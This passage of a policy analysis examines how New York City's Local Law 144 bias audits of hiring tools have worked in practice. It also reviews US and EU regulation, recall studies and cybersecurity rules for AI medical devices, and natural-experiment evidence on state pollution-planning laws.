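If the tool advances only 30 of the 100 women, the ratio drops to 0.6, well below the threshold. Under Local Law 144, the employer must publish that ratio but may keep using the tool, because the law sets no minimum ratio and doesn't require the employer to investigate or repair anything. Other laws against discrimination still apply, so a rejected applicant could use the published figure in a lawsuit.

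Many tools give each applicant a score instead of a yes or no. For these, the auditor counts how many members of each group score above the median for the whole sample. Gerchick and colleagues call this unrealistic, because employers choose their own cut-offs. In an invented example, 52 of 100 men and 48 of 100 women score above the median, so the employer would publish a ratio of 0.48 / 0.52 = 0.92 for women. If the employer interviews only the top 20 applicants, and 15 of them are men, the ratio at that cut-off is 0.05 / 0.15 = 0.33.

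### Eighteen reports from 391 employers

In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues sent 155 student investigators to look for the required documents as a job seeker would. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each of 391 employers, searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed profiles. The researchers then checked what the students had found and asked employers to correct any errors.

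| Employers | Number | Audit reports | Notices to candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without open jobs there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had published both documents. The students couldn't see notices that employers send after someone applies, so the count of notices may be too low. The sample also leans towards employers that hire Cornell graduates, mostly for professional jobs.

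The law applies only if a tool "substantially assists" or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, this means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. The data therefore don't show that about 95% of these employers broke the law.

Suppose two employers buy the same scoring software. One gives the score 40% of the weight and two other criteria 30% each, so the law applies. The other weights all three criteria equally and never uses the score to overrule the other two, so the law doesn't apply. Applicants can't see these weights, and they have no formal way to challenge an employer's decision that its tool is exempt.

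Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases in which an outsider finds no audit report and can't tell whether the employer has broken the law. The employer may not use a hiring algorithm, or may have decided that its algorithm is exempt. It may never have heard of the law or may still be looking for an auditor. It may also have sent the notice by email, put the report on an obscure page, or paid for an audit and then withheld a bad result. Researchers can therefore count employers that comply but can't calculate a violation rate.

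Employers' replies suggest that the exemption matters a great deal. Of the 26 that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them, which nobody outside those companies can check.

The law also gives employers a reason to withhold poor results. Fines for one violation a day would total at most $547,500 a year, while a discrimination case could cost much more. An employer with an impact ratio of 0.6 might reasonably prefer a small risk of a city fine to publishing evidence that could be used against it in court. In the reports that Wright and colleagues collected, only 9 of 386 ratios were below 0.8. Either selective publication or fair tools could explain why so few were that low.

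### What 116 published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues searched for audits over a much longer period, from July 2023 to November 2024. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, each covering one tool used for one type of job. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had published any, although, according to an industry report, more than 98% use applicant tracking software, which often includes automated screening.

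In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This can be consistent with Wright and colleagues' finding of only 9 such ratios in 386, because their 13 distinct reports contained about 30 ratios each. With that many ratios per report, many audits can include a low one even if low ratios are rare. Some low ratios may be due to chance in small groups. All the low ratios that Gerchick and colleagues found involved race, either alone or combined with sex.

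Missing information makes the ratios hard to interpret. In 83% of the audits, the auditor didn't know the race or sex of some applicants, and in several audits the unknown applicants far outnumbered the known ones. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If *s* of a group's *n* known applicants were selected, and *x* applicants are unknown, the group's true selection rate could be anywhere between

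- *s* / (*n* + *x*), if all the unknown applicants belong to the group and the tool rejected them, and
- (*s* + *x*) / (*n* + *x*), if they all belong to the group and the tool selected them.

In the earlier example, 40 of 100 women advanced. If there were also 50 applicants of unknown sex, and all of them were women, the women's rate could be as low as 40/150 = 0.27 if none of them advanced, or as high as 90/150 = 0.60 if all of them did. With the men's rate held at 0.5, the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.53 to 1.2, compared with the published 0.8.

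Across the audits that disclosed how many applicants were unknown, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 in this worst case. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that the unknown applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed that these applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the figure fell to 28%. That share is still large, but it counts ratios that might be below 0.8, and complete data could equally show better results.

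Auditors may also leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. Wright and colleagues found that reports omitted 20% of ratios for this reason, mostly those of Indigenous groups. Excluding small groups makes statistical sense, because a ratio based on six people means little, but the reports then give no information about the smallest groups.

The choice of data is a more basic problem. When an employer has too few real applicants for a meaningful analysis, the auditor may use "test data", which happened in 16% of the reports. In one case the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function. Random scores will be roughly equal across groups however biased the tool is, so such an audit can't detect bias.

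Most reports used data from real applicants, but auditors may pool the data of several employers. An employer with a high cut-off can therefore publish ratios that mostly reflect other companies' lower cut-offs. Several employers that used tools from the vendor HireVue posted audits with many identical figures, probably from the same analysis. Readers usually couldn't tell how much of the data came from the employer named on the report.

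These audits therefore can't establish whether New York's hiring tools are fair, but some companies still made strong claims. In the public version of its audit, which didn't report how many applicants were in each group, one vendor wrote that the audit ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases". One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when it lacked demographic data on the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which this auditor had failed a tool.

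### Interviews with auditors

*Auditing Work* (Groves et al., 2024) draws on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners, many of them auditors, in the second half of 2023. Most liked the law's aim but thought it worked poorly. Several blamed the phrase "substantially assist". Interviewees who knew how the law was drafted said software vendors and large employers had lobbied for a narrower definition. Civil society groups had warned during the public consultation that employers would use the phrase to declare themselves exempt.

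Auditors also struggled to get data. The law binds only the employer, but the vendor usually holds the records, and some vendors refused access or relied on non-disclosure agreements. One client had no data on gender and assumed an even split between men and women, based on the approximate national figure. Auditors reported guessing applicants' race or sex from their names, which the city's rules forbid.

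The rules leave so much freedom in selecting data that a dishonest auditor could, in one interviewee's words, "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". The same interviewee criticised the impact ratio. Analysts traditionally decide which groups to protect before they look at the data, whereas Local Law 144 compares every group with whichever one did best. The interviewee said this undermined the statistical test and made it easier to pick data that gave favourable results. Critics of the four-fifths rule add that its 0.8 threshold is an arbitrary compromise with no empirical basis.

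The interviews also provide the best evidence that bad results go unpublished. Wright and colleagues, in a companion project, report that several auditors had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. Auditors also said that many, and perhaps most, tools on the market fall below the four-fifths threshold. They have some reason to describe the problem as common, because they sell audits and advice, but they have also seen results that nobody else has.

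### The State Comptroller's audit

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the city enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper reports that the Comptroller's staff judged enforcement "ineffective".

The agency had relied mainly on complaints and received very few. The Comptroller's staff tested the complaint system by calling the city's 311 hotline, and 75% of their calls never reached the agency. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that an operator told one caller to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law. Even a perfect hotline would have been of limited use, because applicants rarely know that a tool has scored them.

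The agency had also reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and how companies posted the results. The agency had written an enforcement workbook but hadn't used it for these reviews, and it hadn't consulted the city's technology office.

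These were potential violations that the Comptroller's staff had not proved. But the gap between 1 and 17 is striking because the documents were public and the companies were the easy cases. The agency had taken their names from lists of employers with published audits, which researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled, so the sample left out employers that had published nothing.

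The agency replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to track complaints properly, consult technical experts, monitor the yearly deadline and ask for demonstrations of tools. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to fully investigate the potential violations that the Comptroller's staff had found. The agency's statement is weak evidence that employers were complying, because it had barely looked for violations and didn't plan to look much harder.

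Wright and colleagues had written that the law gives the agency no power to investigate on its own initiative. The Comptroller's staff concluded instead that the agency could have acted without complaints but rarely did.

Enforcement may have become tougher in 2026. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the agency has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, a research division, and more money and staff. The law firm advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. In October, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported that Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws. But in August, *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) still warned employers not to mistake "quiet enforcement activity" for low risk. Law firms have an interest in making enforcement sound imminent, and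 a larger budget isn't evidence that the agency has examined any hiring tools.

### Whether any employer changed a tool

No study of Local Law 144 has shown that an employer or vendor made a hiring tool fairer because of an audit. The closest thing to a documented change comes from one employer, which told Wright and colleagues that it used automated tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York City, in order to comply with the law. Nobody checked this independently. If true, the law changed how the employer hired, but applicants may not have benefited. Human reviewers can also be biased, and no law requires employers to publish impact ratios for human decisions.

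Another employer removed its audit report from its website before the students began their search. An archived copy shows ratios below 0.8 for two groups. The employer might have stopped using the tool or only hidden the result, and it didn't reply when the researchers asked.

The law requires a new audit every year, but the published reports make it hard to tell whether a tool has improved. Gerchick and colleagues found matching 2024 reports for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some of the later reports appeared to reuse data from the earlier period, and reports often omitted the tool's version number. A better ratio in the second year could therefore be due to a repaired tool, different applicants or a different selection of data. Some employers also overwrote the first report by posting the new one at the same address.

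Groves and colleagues' interviewees said that some clients began to keep better records of their AI systems, and that staff felt more entitled to question how their company used them. One auditor compared clients' reactions to the stages of grief, beginning with denial that the data could be right and ending in acceptance. This suggests that companies can learn unwelcome facts from compulsory measurements. The researchers didn't establish what those companies then did to their tools.

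The city itself may provide better evidence. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study and public report on how algorithmic and automated employment decision tools affect employees.

### Separating the type of rule from its scope and enforcement

The small number of reports is mostly due to the law's narrow scope and weak enforcement. Requiring every covered tool to reach a ratio of 0.8 would not have fixed either problem, because employers could still have given the score slightly less weight and declared themselves exempt, and the agency would still have relied on complaints. Wright and colleagues propose that the law cover any system that turns applicants' data into a simple score or ranking, however the employer says it uses the result. Gerchick and colleagues would make employers register an audit with the agency before using a tool, which would make it much easier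 to identify a missing audit as a violation.

The type of rule explains a different failure. The law required employers to publish audits but not to act on them, so an employer that published a ratio below 0.8 had fully complied. Stricter enforcement would only have produced more such reports.

Supporters of the law were always optimistic in expecting applicants to put pressure on employers by avoiding those with biased tools. The students clicked through 17 to 19 pages on average in searches that often found nothing, and none of the reports explained the figures well enough to guide a decision. Lawyers and journalists could make better use of the reports if the city kept them in one public place. New York hasn't tried that, so its experience doesn't prove that compulsory publication can't work. But without a minimum ratio or any legal protection for employers that publish, those with the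 worst results have the strongest reason not to publish.

Adding a minimum ratio would turn the law into a performance standard and require employers to fix or abandon tools that fail. It would also give employers more reason to cheat. An employer that can choose its auditor, pool its data with other companies' or substitute random scores could reach a ratio of 0.8 without changing the tool. The law would therefore also need to require that audits use data the employer doesn't select and test the tool at the cut-off the employer actually uses.

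Illinois and Connecticut have taken different approaches. Cunningham and Witt report that since January 2026 Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that in effect discriminates against a protected group, and from using zip codes as a proxy for one. The Illinois law regulates the result directly, but it sets no numerical threshold and requires no audit, so someone has to detect the discrimination first. Connecticut's law, which starts in October 2027, requires detailed notices to applicants and employees but no audit. It also lets courts consider an employer's anti-bias testing in discrimination claims. This could reward employers that find and fix problems, or encourage symbolic compliance if judges give credit for a test without examining its results.

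## Approval and recall records of AI medical devices

Makers of medical devices have less freedom than New York employers, who could publish a poor audit result and keep using the tool. A regulator or an outside body can keep most higher-risk devices off the market, and companies must report many of the faults that appear after sale. AI products have gone through this system for three decades. *AEGIS*, a proposal for supervising medical AI after sale, counts more than 1,500 AI devices that the FDA, the American regulator, had authorised by June 2026.

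Some AI medical devices are programs that run on ordinary hospital computers, and others are scanners or monitors with built-in AI. Public records show what clinical evidence supported many of them and which ones their makers later recalled. In American law, a recall can mean correcting a product, such as by updating its software, as well as removing it from the market.

### Quality systems and clearance in the United States

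The oldest part of the American system is a process mandate. Rules on manufacturing practice have applied to device makers since 1978, and rules on design since 1997. The latest version, which took effect on 2 February 2026, adopts ISO 13485, an international standard for device makers' quality management systems, and specifically requires risk management, according to the FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)* (2026). The agency considers the old and new requirements substantially similar overall, so the revision probably gave few companies a reason to change a product. Inspections changed more, because the FDA replaced its inspection method on the same day.

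Two further standards describe how to manage risk (ISO 14971) and how to develop and maintain medical software (IEC 62304). IEC 62304 requires more design records and testing where a fault could cause more serious injury, but it doesn't specify how many tumours a program must find. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* warns against treating such standards as law everywhere just because they are relevant.

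Before sale, most AI devices go through 510(k) clearance, in which the company must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a similar device already legally on the market. Hayes (2025), in *Study*, reports that 877 of the 903 AI devices authorised up to August 2024 took this route.

A company seeking clearance submits some test results and a comparison with an older device, but it doesn't have to run a new study on patients. Clearance therefore works like a performance standard set by the older device. The standard is demanding if that device was excellent, but if nobody ever tested it properly, a new device can be equivalent to it and still be poor.

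### Changes approved in advance

AI developers often want to retrain a model after sale, and a fresh application for every update would be slow. The FDA can therefore approve a "predetermined change control plan" together with the device. According to FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the plan should have three parts:

1. a description of the planned changes;
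2. the method for developing, testing and releasing them;
3. an assessment of their likely effects.

The company may then make those changes without a new application, but it must follow the plan exactly. Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* adds that an update needs a new submission if it can't meet the plan's acceptance criteria. A plan doesn't let a model keep learning unsupervised or take on a new medical use.

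Fibresolve is a program that helps diagnose a disease that scars the lungs. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* reports that Fibresolve's updated model had to meet the same preset targets as the original for sensitivity (the share of patients with the disease that it detects) and specificity (the share of patients without the disease that it correctly clears). The developers had to test the updated model on patients whose data they had not used for training and confirm that it did no worse than the old version in subgroups of patients.

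The plan is a document, but its most important content is a test with a pass mark that the FDA accepted beforehand. If an update fell short, the company would have to go back to the FDA to lower the pass mark, whereas it could lower one it had set itself.

Chen, Teng and colleagues (2025), in *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls*, attribute half of AI device recalls to the design of the device or its software, and find that software changes also contribute substantially. None of the recall studies separates devices with a change plan from those without one, so it isn't known whether the plans prevent bad updates.

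### Security requirements for connected devices

Since March 2023, a law known as section 524B has set requirements for "cyber devices", which contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. The FDA interprets the second condition broadly, and a USB port can be enough. Under U.S. Code's *Ensuring cybersecurity of devices*, the company must:

1. submit a plan for finding and addressing vulnerabilities after sale;
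2. maintain processes that give "reasonable assurance" that the device is secure;
3. make patches available, on a regular cycle for known unacceptable vulnerabilities and as soon as possible for critical ones;
4. give the FDA a software bill of materials, which is a list of the software components in the device.

Most of these requirements are for planning and paperwork. The duty to provide patches comes closest to mandating a technical control, because the company has to change its code. But a patch has no effect until a hospital installs it, and the FDA doesn't regulate how health systems use their devices.

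The statute doesn't mention encryption or passwords, but FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) recommends many such mechanisms. For example, it recommends that devices use strong cryptography to check who is connecting to them, reject software updates they can't verify as genuine, and not have the same password on every unit.

This FDA guidance isn't binding, but the FDA also decides whether a device reaches the market. In one of the guidance's examples, software that raises alarms at a central nursing station lacks the encryption needed against a newly discovered threat. The FDA could ask for more data and, if the data were inadequate, would probably find the software not equivalent to its predicate. A maker that wants clearance may therefore have to add encryption even though no statute mentions it.

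### The European rules

The EU's Medical Device Regulation classifies devices by risk. Makers of most Class I devices declare conformity themselves, while higher classes need review by an outside notified body. *A Reproducible and Explainable Deep Learning Framework for Dermoscopic Image Analysis* notes that most AI software for diagnostic support falls into Class IIa or IIb, so it needs this review before sale. From August 2028, the review will also have to cover the AI Act's high-risk requirements.

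The notified body reviews the company's quality system and its evidence of safety and performance. *Regulatory Approaches to Cybersecurity Risk Management for AI-Enabled Medical Device Software* finds that the EU, the United States and South Korea expect similar evidence of secure development, including risk assessments and test results. They differ mainly in how they present the requirement, with some using checklists of documents and others using general statements of what the device must achieve.

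Europe's device rules have no close equivalent of the American change plan. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* explains that companies handle changes mainly through their quality systems and their notified body. The AI Act's exemption for changes described in advance doesn't specify how detailed the description must be.

The table shows what each rule asks for.

| Rule | Document | Test | Mechanism in the product |
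|---|---|---|---|
| US quality system rule | Procedures, risk files, complaint records | Checks against the maker's own specifications | None named |
| IEC 62304 | Plans and records for developing and maintaining software | Checks against the maker's own software requirements | None named |
| 510(k) clearance | Comparison with an earlier device | Performance tests; new patient studies usually optional | None named |
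| US change plan | Planned changes and their likely effects | Every update must meet agreed criteria | None named |
| Section 524B | Vulnerability plan, list of components | Whatever evidence of security the FDA requires | Patches after sale |
| FDA security guidance (not binding) | Threat analysis, description of the design | Security testing | Encryption, identity checks, verified updates |
| EU device rules, higher classes | Quality system and technical file | Evidence that a notified body examines | Mostly left to the maker |

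These laws mostly specify documents and tests, and seldom name a mechanism. The details are still changing. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that the FDA plans to issue guidance on AI, among other subjects, in fiscal year 2027.

### Recalls of 950 AI devices

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched the 950 AI devices on the FDA's list with the agency's recall database as of November 2024. It found 182 recall events involving 60 of the devices (6.3%). Errors in diagnosis or measurement caused 109 of the events, and delayed or lost functions caused 44. Most of the rest involved physical or biochemical hazards.

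Of the 182 events, 79 (43.4%) occurred within a year of the device's clearance. Lee and colleagues say this is about double the rate in an earlier study of all 510(k) devices. Part of the difference could be because many AI devices are recent, and a device cleared in 2023 can't have been recalled in its fourth year by 2024.

But the early problems are at least partly real. Allowing for how long each device had been on the market, Lee and colleagues also estimated that 3.4% of devices are recalled within one year, 6.5% within three and 8.2% within five. The risk in the first year is therefore about twice the annual risk over the next two years. Testing before sale ought to catch at least some of these early faults.

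Lee and colleagues then checked the FDA's public summaries for clinical validation, meaning a test on patients or on existing patient data. They give the share of recalled devices without any reported validation by type of company:

| Type of company | Recalled devices without reported validation |
|---|---|
| Private | 40% |
| Established public company | 77.7% |
| Smaller public company | 96.9% |

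The paper doesn't report what share of the recalled devices had no reported validation, but its averages allow an estimate. Recalled devices with no reported validation averaged 3.4 recalls each, and those with validation averaged about 2. With 182 recalls across 60 devices, these averages imply that roughly 45 devices, or three-quarters, had no reported validation.

After adjusting for company type, medical specialty and whether clearance came before 2020, Lee and colleagues found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without validation as for those with it (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). Because recalls are uncommon, devices without validation were nearly three times as likely to be recalled. Tinglong Dai, one of the researchers, blamed the clearance rules, telling MedTech Dive of clinical studies, "Unfortunately, it's not required, and so people don't do it."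 The researchers suggest requiring prospective studies, or making clearances expire unless the company supplies confirming data.

Dai's remark is too sweeping for AI devices as a whole. Windecker, Baj and colleagues' *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (2025) found that 505 of 903 devices had a reported clinical study. Many companies evidently run studies even though no general rule requires them, but their summaries often leave out basic details such as the study design.

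### The study of 903 devices

Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, used the same 903 devices to test the link with recalls more carefully. The raw figures look much like Lee and colleagues' result:

| Clinical study in the public record | Devices | Recalled | Share recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 505 | 13 | 2.6% |
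| No | 218 | 17 | 7.8% |
| Not stated | 180 | 13 | 7.2% |

Devices without a reported study had about three times the recall rate of the others. Ren and colleagues then adjusted for other device features and reported a hazard ratio, which compares how quickly recalls occur in two groups, with 1 meaning no difference. For devices with missing information about a study, the ratio was 1.39, with a 95% credible interval from 0.84 to 3.52. The data are therefore compatible with a large increase in risk, no increase, or a slight reduction.

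Ren and colleagues nevertheless describe missing information as one of the most significant factors. They counted a factor as increasing risk if their model gave at least an 80% probability that the ratio was above 1, a fairly lenient test. For a typical device with no reported safety problems, the estimated chance of recall within a year is 3.7% with a clinical study, 4.9% without one and 5.4% if the record doesn't say whether there was one. The intervals around these estimates overlap almost completely.

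Whether a device includes hardware seems to matter much more. Makers recalled 12.1% of the devices that combined software with equipment, but 2.1% of the standalone programs. After adjustment, the hazard ratio was 4.45 (interval 1.92 to 10.66). Makers can recall a scanner because of a faulty part unrelated to its AI. If scanner makers also tend to rely on engineering tests instead of clinical studies, the lack of clinical studies would appear to cause recalls that actually come from the hardware. Lee and colleagues adjusted for medical specialty but not for whether a device included hardware.

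On the other hand, the figure of 1.39 may be too low. Ren and colleagues' method pulls weak effects towards zero to avoid false alarms in a small dataset. Their model also adjusts for problem reports filed after sale. If poor testing leads to faults that result first in problem reports and then in a recall, this adjustment hides part of the harm from poor testing.

The two studies cover nearly the same devices, so they don't independently confirm each other. Lee and colleagues found 60 devices with a recall, while Ren and colleagues found 43. Three more months of data and 47 more devices probably can't explain that gap. The two teams must have matched recalls to devices differently, and with so few recalls, a handful of changed matches could noticeably alter the results.

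### Recalled devices as the standard for new ones

A larger study, Everhart, Sen and colleagues' *Association Between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices* (2023), examined the comparison on which 510(k) clearance depends. It covers 35,176 devices of all kinds that the FDA cleared between 2003 and 2018. By the end of 2020, 4,007 of them (11.4%) had been recalled under one of the two more serious recall classes.

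Everhart and colleagues used a program to extract the predicates, or older devices, that each application cited, and checked whether they had ongoing recalls. Nearly 94% of applications cited none with ongoing recalls. In 0.8% of applications, or about 280 devices, the predicates had three or more ongoing recalls in total. These new devices were 9.3 percentage points more likely to be recalled later than devices whose predicates had no ongoing recalls (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 15.8). Citing more predicates was also associated with a somewhat higher risk of recall, and citing older ones with a slightly lower risk.

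The most worrying explanation is that companies copy a flawed design and regulators clear it because the new device really is similar to the old one, which would be another case of narrow compliance. A more innocent explanation is that some kinds of device, such as complicated pumps, have more recalls than others, and companies cite old pumps when seeking clearance for new ones. Everhart and colleagues call their analysis exploratory and don't claim to have settled the cause.

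Regulators could act on the finding without settling it, for instance by asking for extra tests whenever a predicate has an open recall. In 2023 the FDA published draft guidance on choosing predicates and on when to require clinical data. MedTech Dive reported in August 2025 that the agency hadn't finalised either.

### What recall counts leave out

Recalls depend heavily on how many people use a device. If a fault appears once in 10,000 scans, a thousand hospitals using the product will soon notice it, but three hospitals may never do so. In Lee and colleagues' data, publicly traded companies made 53.2% of the AI devices but accounted for 91.8% of recall events and 98.7% of recalled units. They suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too early. Greater sales are at least as plausible an explanation, and neither study of AI devices adjusted for sales.

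Recalls also depend on companies looking for faults and admitting to them. GAO's *Medical Device Recalls* (2025), a report by the US Congress's audit office, counts 3,934 device recalls from fiscal year 2020 to 2024, all voluntary. A company with a good quality system should investigate complaints, find the cause and correct it, which produces a recall, while a careless company might ignore the same complaints and have no recalls. In Ren and colleagues' study, 22 of the 43 recalled devices had no matching problem report or safety notice in the databases searched. Their makers may have found the faults themselves, which would suggest that internal monitoring worked, or the search may have missed some reports.

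*AEGIS* points out that the FDA's database of adverse events can't capture a gradual loss of accuracy, because that isn't a reportable event. A program could therefore miss slightly more tumours each year, as hospitals replace their scanners, without ever being recalled.

Even the number of unresolved recalls is hard to interpret. Lee and colleagues found that 108 of the 182 recalls were still open, 20 of them after more than three years. Some of these may concern devices that the maker repaired long ago, rather than faulty devices still in use. 24x7's *GAO Report Finds FDA Struggles to Meet Medical Device Recall Termination Goals* reports that the FDA is slow to close recalls, and the lawyers Newberger, Mullen and Walsh (2025), in *Recalls*, note GAO's finding that the agency has too few staff to oversee them properly.

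The biggest limitation for comparing types of rule is that nearly all these devices came under the same quality system rules. With no similar devices outside those rules for comparison, the recall studies can't show whether the rules work. The devices did differ in whether the company had reported a clinical study, but that was often the company's own choice. Careful companies may both run more studies and build better devices. If so, requiring a careless company to run a study might help less than the figures suggest.

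Clinical validation tests a device's results and adds no mechanism to the product, so it isn't a technical control either. Without a required level of accuracy, a company can run the test, get a mediocre result and still seek clearance. If the link between validation and recalls is real, it supports performance testing before sale but is little evidence on whether regulators should require mechanisms. Regulators could test the value of validation fairly by making it compulsory for some types of device first, then comparing their recalls with those of similar types not yet covered.

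### European results

Much less outcome data is available from Europe. European rules require manufacturers to issue field safety notices when they correct a device, and national authorities publish them. Ren and colleagues collected notices from 18 European countries, including the UK and Switzerland, for the 903 devices they studied, and had 179 left after removing duplicates and irrelevant ones.

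Devices in these notices were more likely to have been recalled in the United States. Makers had recalled 7 of the 25 devices that appeared only in the European notices, compared with 22 of the 826 that appeared in neither the notices nor the FDA's problem reports. The adjusted hazard ratio was 4.28, with an interval from 1.01 to 13.10. Ren and colleagues cite this as a reason to combine databases, so that regulators notice problems sooner. Some of the overlap probably counts the same repair twice, though, because a company that corrects a fault worldwide may issue both a European notice and an American recall.

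The notices can't show how well notified bodies review devices. Ren and colleagues started from the FDA's list, so they missed AI devices sold only in Europe, and they didn't record each device's class or what its notified body had examined. To judge the reviews, researchers would need a list of all AI devices on the European market, with separate recall rates for those that a notified body examined and those that the maker certified alone. Even then the two groups would differ, because notified bodies review the riskier devices.

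European device rules seem to have affected which products companies sell. Medcrypt's *From QMSR to the EU CRA* (2026) cites an EU-commissioned study in which more than half of European device companies had cut their product ranges to cope with the rules, and 17% had stopped making devices altogether. The figures don't show whether companies dropped unsafe products, which would benefit patients, or useful ones that sold in small numbers, which would hurt them.

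### Whether the security law changed devices

No study has compared the security of devices designed before and after section 524B took effect. Researchers could do so by checking devices for shared passwords or unencrypted connections, although they would first have to obtain the devices.

The closest evidence is Medcrypt's *What the Medical Device Industry Can Learn From Past Cybersecurity Vulnerability Disclosures* (2025), which analyses US government advisories about flaws in medical devices from 2013 to 2024. Medcrypt sells security products and services to device makers, so it benefits when the problem looks serious. User authentication problems and coding errors still caused 59.8% of the vulnerabilities. References to patches fell by 22% in 2024, the first full year after the law took effect.

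That fall is weak evidence against the law. An advisory in 2024 could easily concern a device that reached the market years earlier and isn't covered by the requirements. According to Healthcare IT News' *It's time FDA and CISA update their medical device agreement, says GAO*, a device submitted before March 2023 is exempt unless its maker files a new application for a change. Morgan Lewis' *From Vulnerability to Violation* (2025) notes that the FDA's 2025 guidance did not address how old devices that can no longer receive updates could comply. Hospitals keep equipment for many years, so even a very effective law would take a long time to affect such counts.

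Medcrypt also found that only 27 of the 40 largest manufacturers had a public programme through which outsiders could report security flaws. Section 524B requires every plan that a company submits to include a procedure for handling such reports. Some of the other 13 may not have submitted a connected device since March 2023, or may handle reports without advertising a programme, but these reasons seem unlikely to explain all 13. Some companies may have described a procedure to the FDA that an outside researcher would struggle to find.

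Enforcement has only recently become visible. Medcrypt reports that inspectors have checked companies' security processes under section 524B since February 2026. In January the FDA published what appears to be its first warning letter to cite a cybersecurity failure, addressed to Beta Bionics, which makes an insulin pump. The company had already fixed the flaw with a software update, but the FDA faulted it for not reporting the correction within ten working days, as an older rule requires. This is the reverse of paper compliance, since the technical fix worked but the required document was missing. The agency still needs the report to check whether the fix was adequate and reached users.

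Hospitals may put more pressure on device makers than inspectors do. Medcrypt cites a 2026 survey by the security company RunSafe in which 56% of healthcare organisations said they had rejected a device on security grounds, up from 46% a year earlier. The list of software components that the law requires could help them do so. A hospital that obtains the list can check within minutes whether a newly discovered flaw affects its equipment, and refuse to buy from a company that hasn't supplied a patch.

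## Comparisons of regulated and unregulated firms

Almost all device makers must follow the same quality system rules, which leaves few unregulated ones to compare them with. In other fields, a rule has sometimes covered companies in one state but not in the next, or applied to some companies earlier than others. Economists call this a natural experiment. Nobody assigns the companies at random, but those outside the rule give a rough idea of what the others would have done without it.

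Difference-in-differences estimates a law's effect by subtracting the change at unregulated firms from the change at regulated ones. Suppose, hypothetically, that chemical releases fall from 100,000 pounds a year to 70,000 at factories in a state with a new law, and from 100,000 to 85,000 at similar factories elsewhere. The law's estimated effect is a cut of 15,000 pounds, not the 30,000 that a before-and-after comparison of the regulated factories would give. The method assumes that both groups would have followed the same trend without the law, which is doubtful if the state passed the law because its industry was already changing.

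The US Environmental Protection Agency's 33/50 programme shows why the comparison group matters. The agency invited more than 5,000 companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals by a third by 1992 and by half by 1995. By 1994, releases had fallen by more than the target. Yet Vidovic and Khanna (2011) found that participation was not associated with the decline, which seems to have had other causes.

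### Pollution planning in 14 states

The best natural experiment on a process mandate comes from toxics planning laws like the one in Massachusetts, which didn't force factories to follow their plans. Fourteen states adopted such laws in the 1990s. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, compared factories in those states with factories elsewhere, just over 31,000 in all. The data came from the Toxics Release Inventory, a public register where factories report their releases of listed chemicals every year.

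Plants under the planning laws had larger decreases in the total weight of chemicals they released. They were also more likely to carry out source reduction, which means changing a product, raw material or process to produce less waste.

Coglianese and Nash, in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, report that a companion study by Bennear found that plants covered by the laws cut their releases by nearly 60,000 pounds more, on average, than comparable plants. Long-running factories in a similar dataset released an average of about 250,000 pounds a year. If the 60,000 pounds is also an annual figure, the effect was substantial, although a few very large polluters raise both averages.

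Planning plausibly led to these cuts through source reduction. In *The Impact of Pollution Prevention on Toxic Environmental Releases*, Ranson, Cox and colleagues (2015) examined 334,000 source reduction projects at 21,550 American facilities. They compared each targeted chemical with other chemicals at the same facility, and then with the same chemical at other facilities in the same industry. The average project cut releases of the targeted chemical by 9–16% in the year it began.

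Changing raw materials greatly reduced releases, while inventory control, such as better labelling and procedures to use materials before they expire, had no detectable effect. A factory could therefore complete every project in its plan and still release as much as before.

These results count against the view that process mandates produce only paperwork. They also fit the prediction that such mandates work best where planning uncovers savings, because a factory that wastes less of a chemical has to buy less of it. Some AI risks are similar. A company that discovers its customer service bot gives wrong answers has a commercial reason to fix it. But it may gain little from fixing hiring software that unfairly rejects good applicants, since those applicants aren't its customers. Bennear's result therefore supports process mandates more strongly for the first kind of AI risk than for the second.

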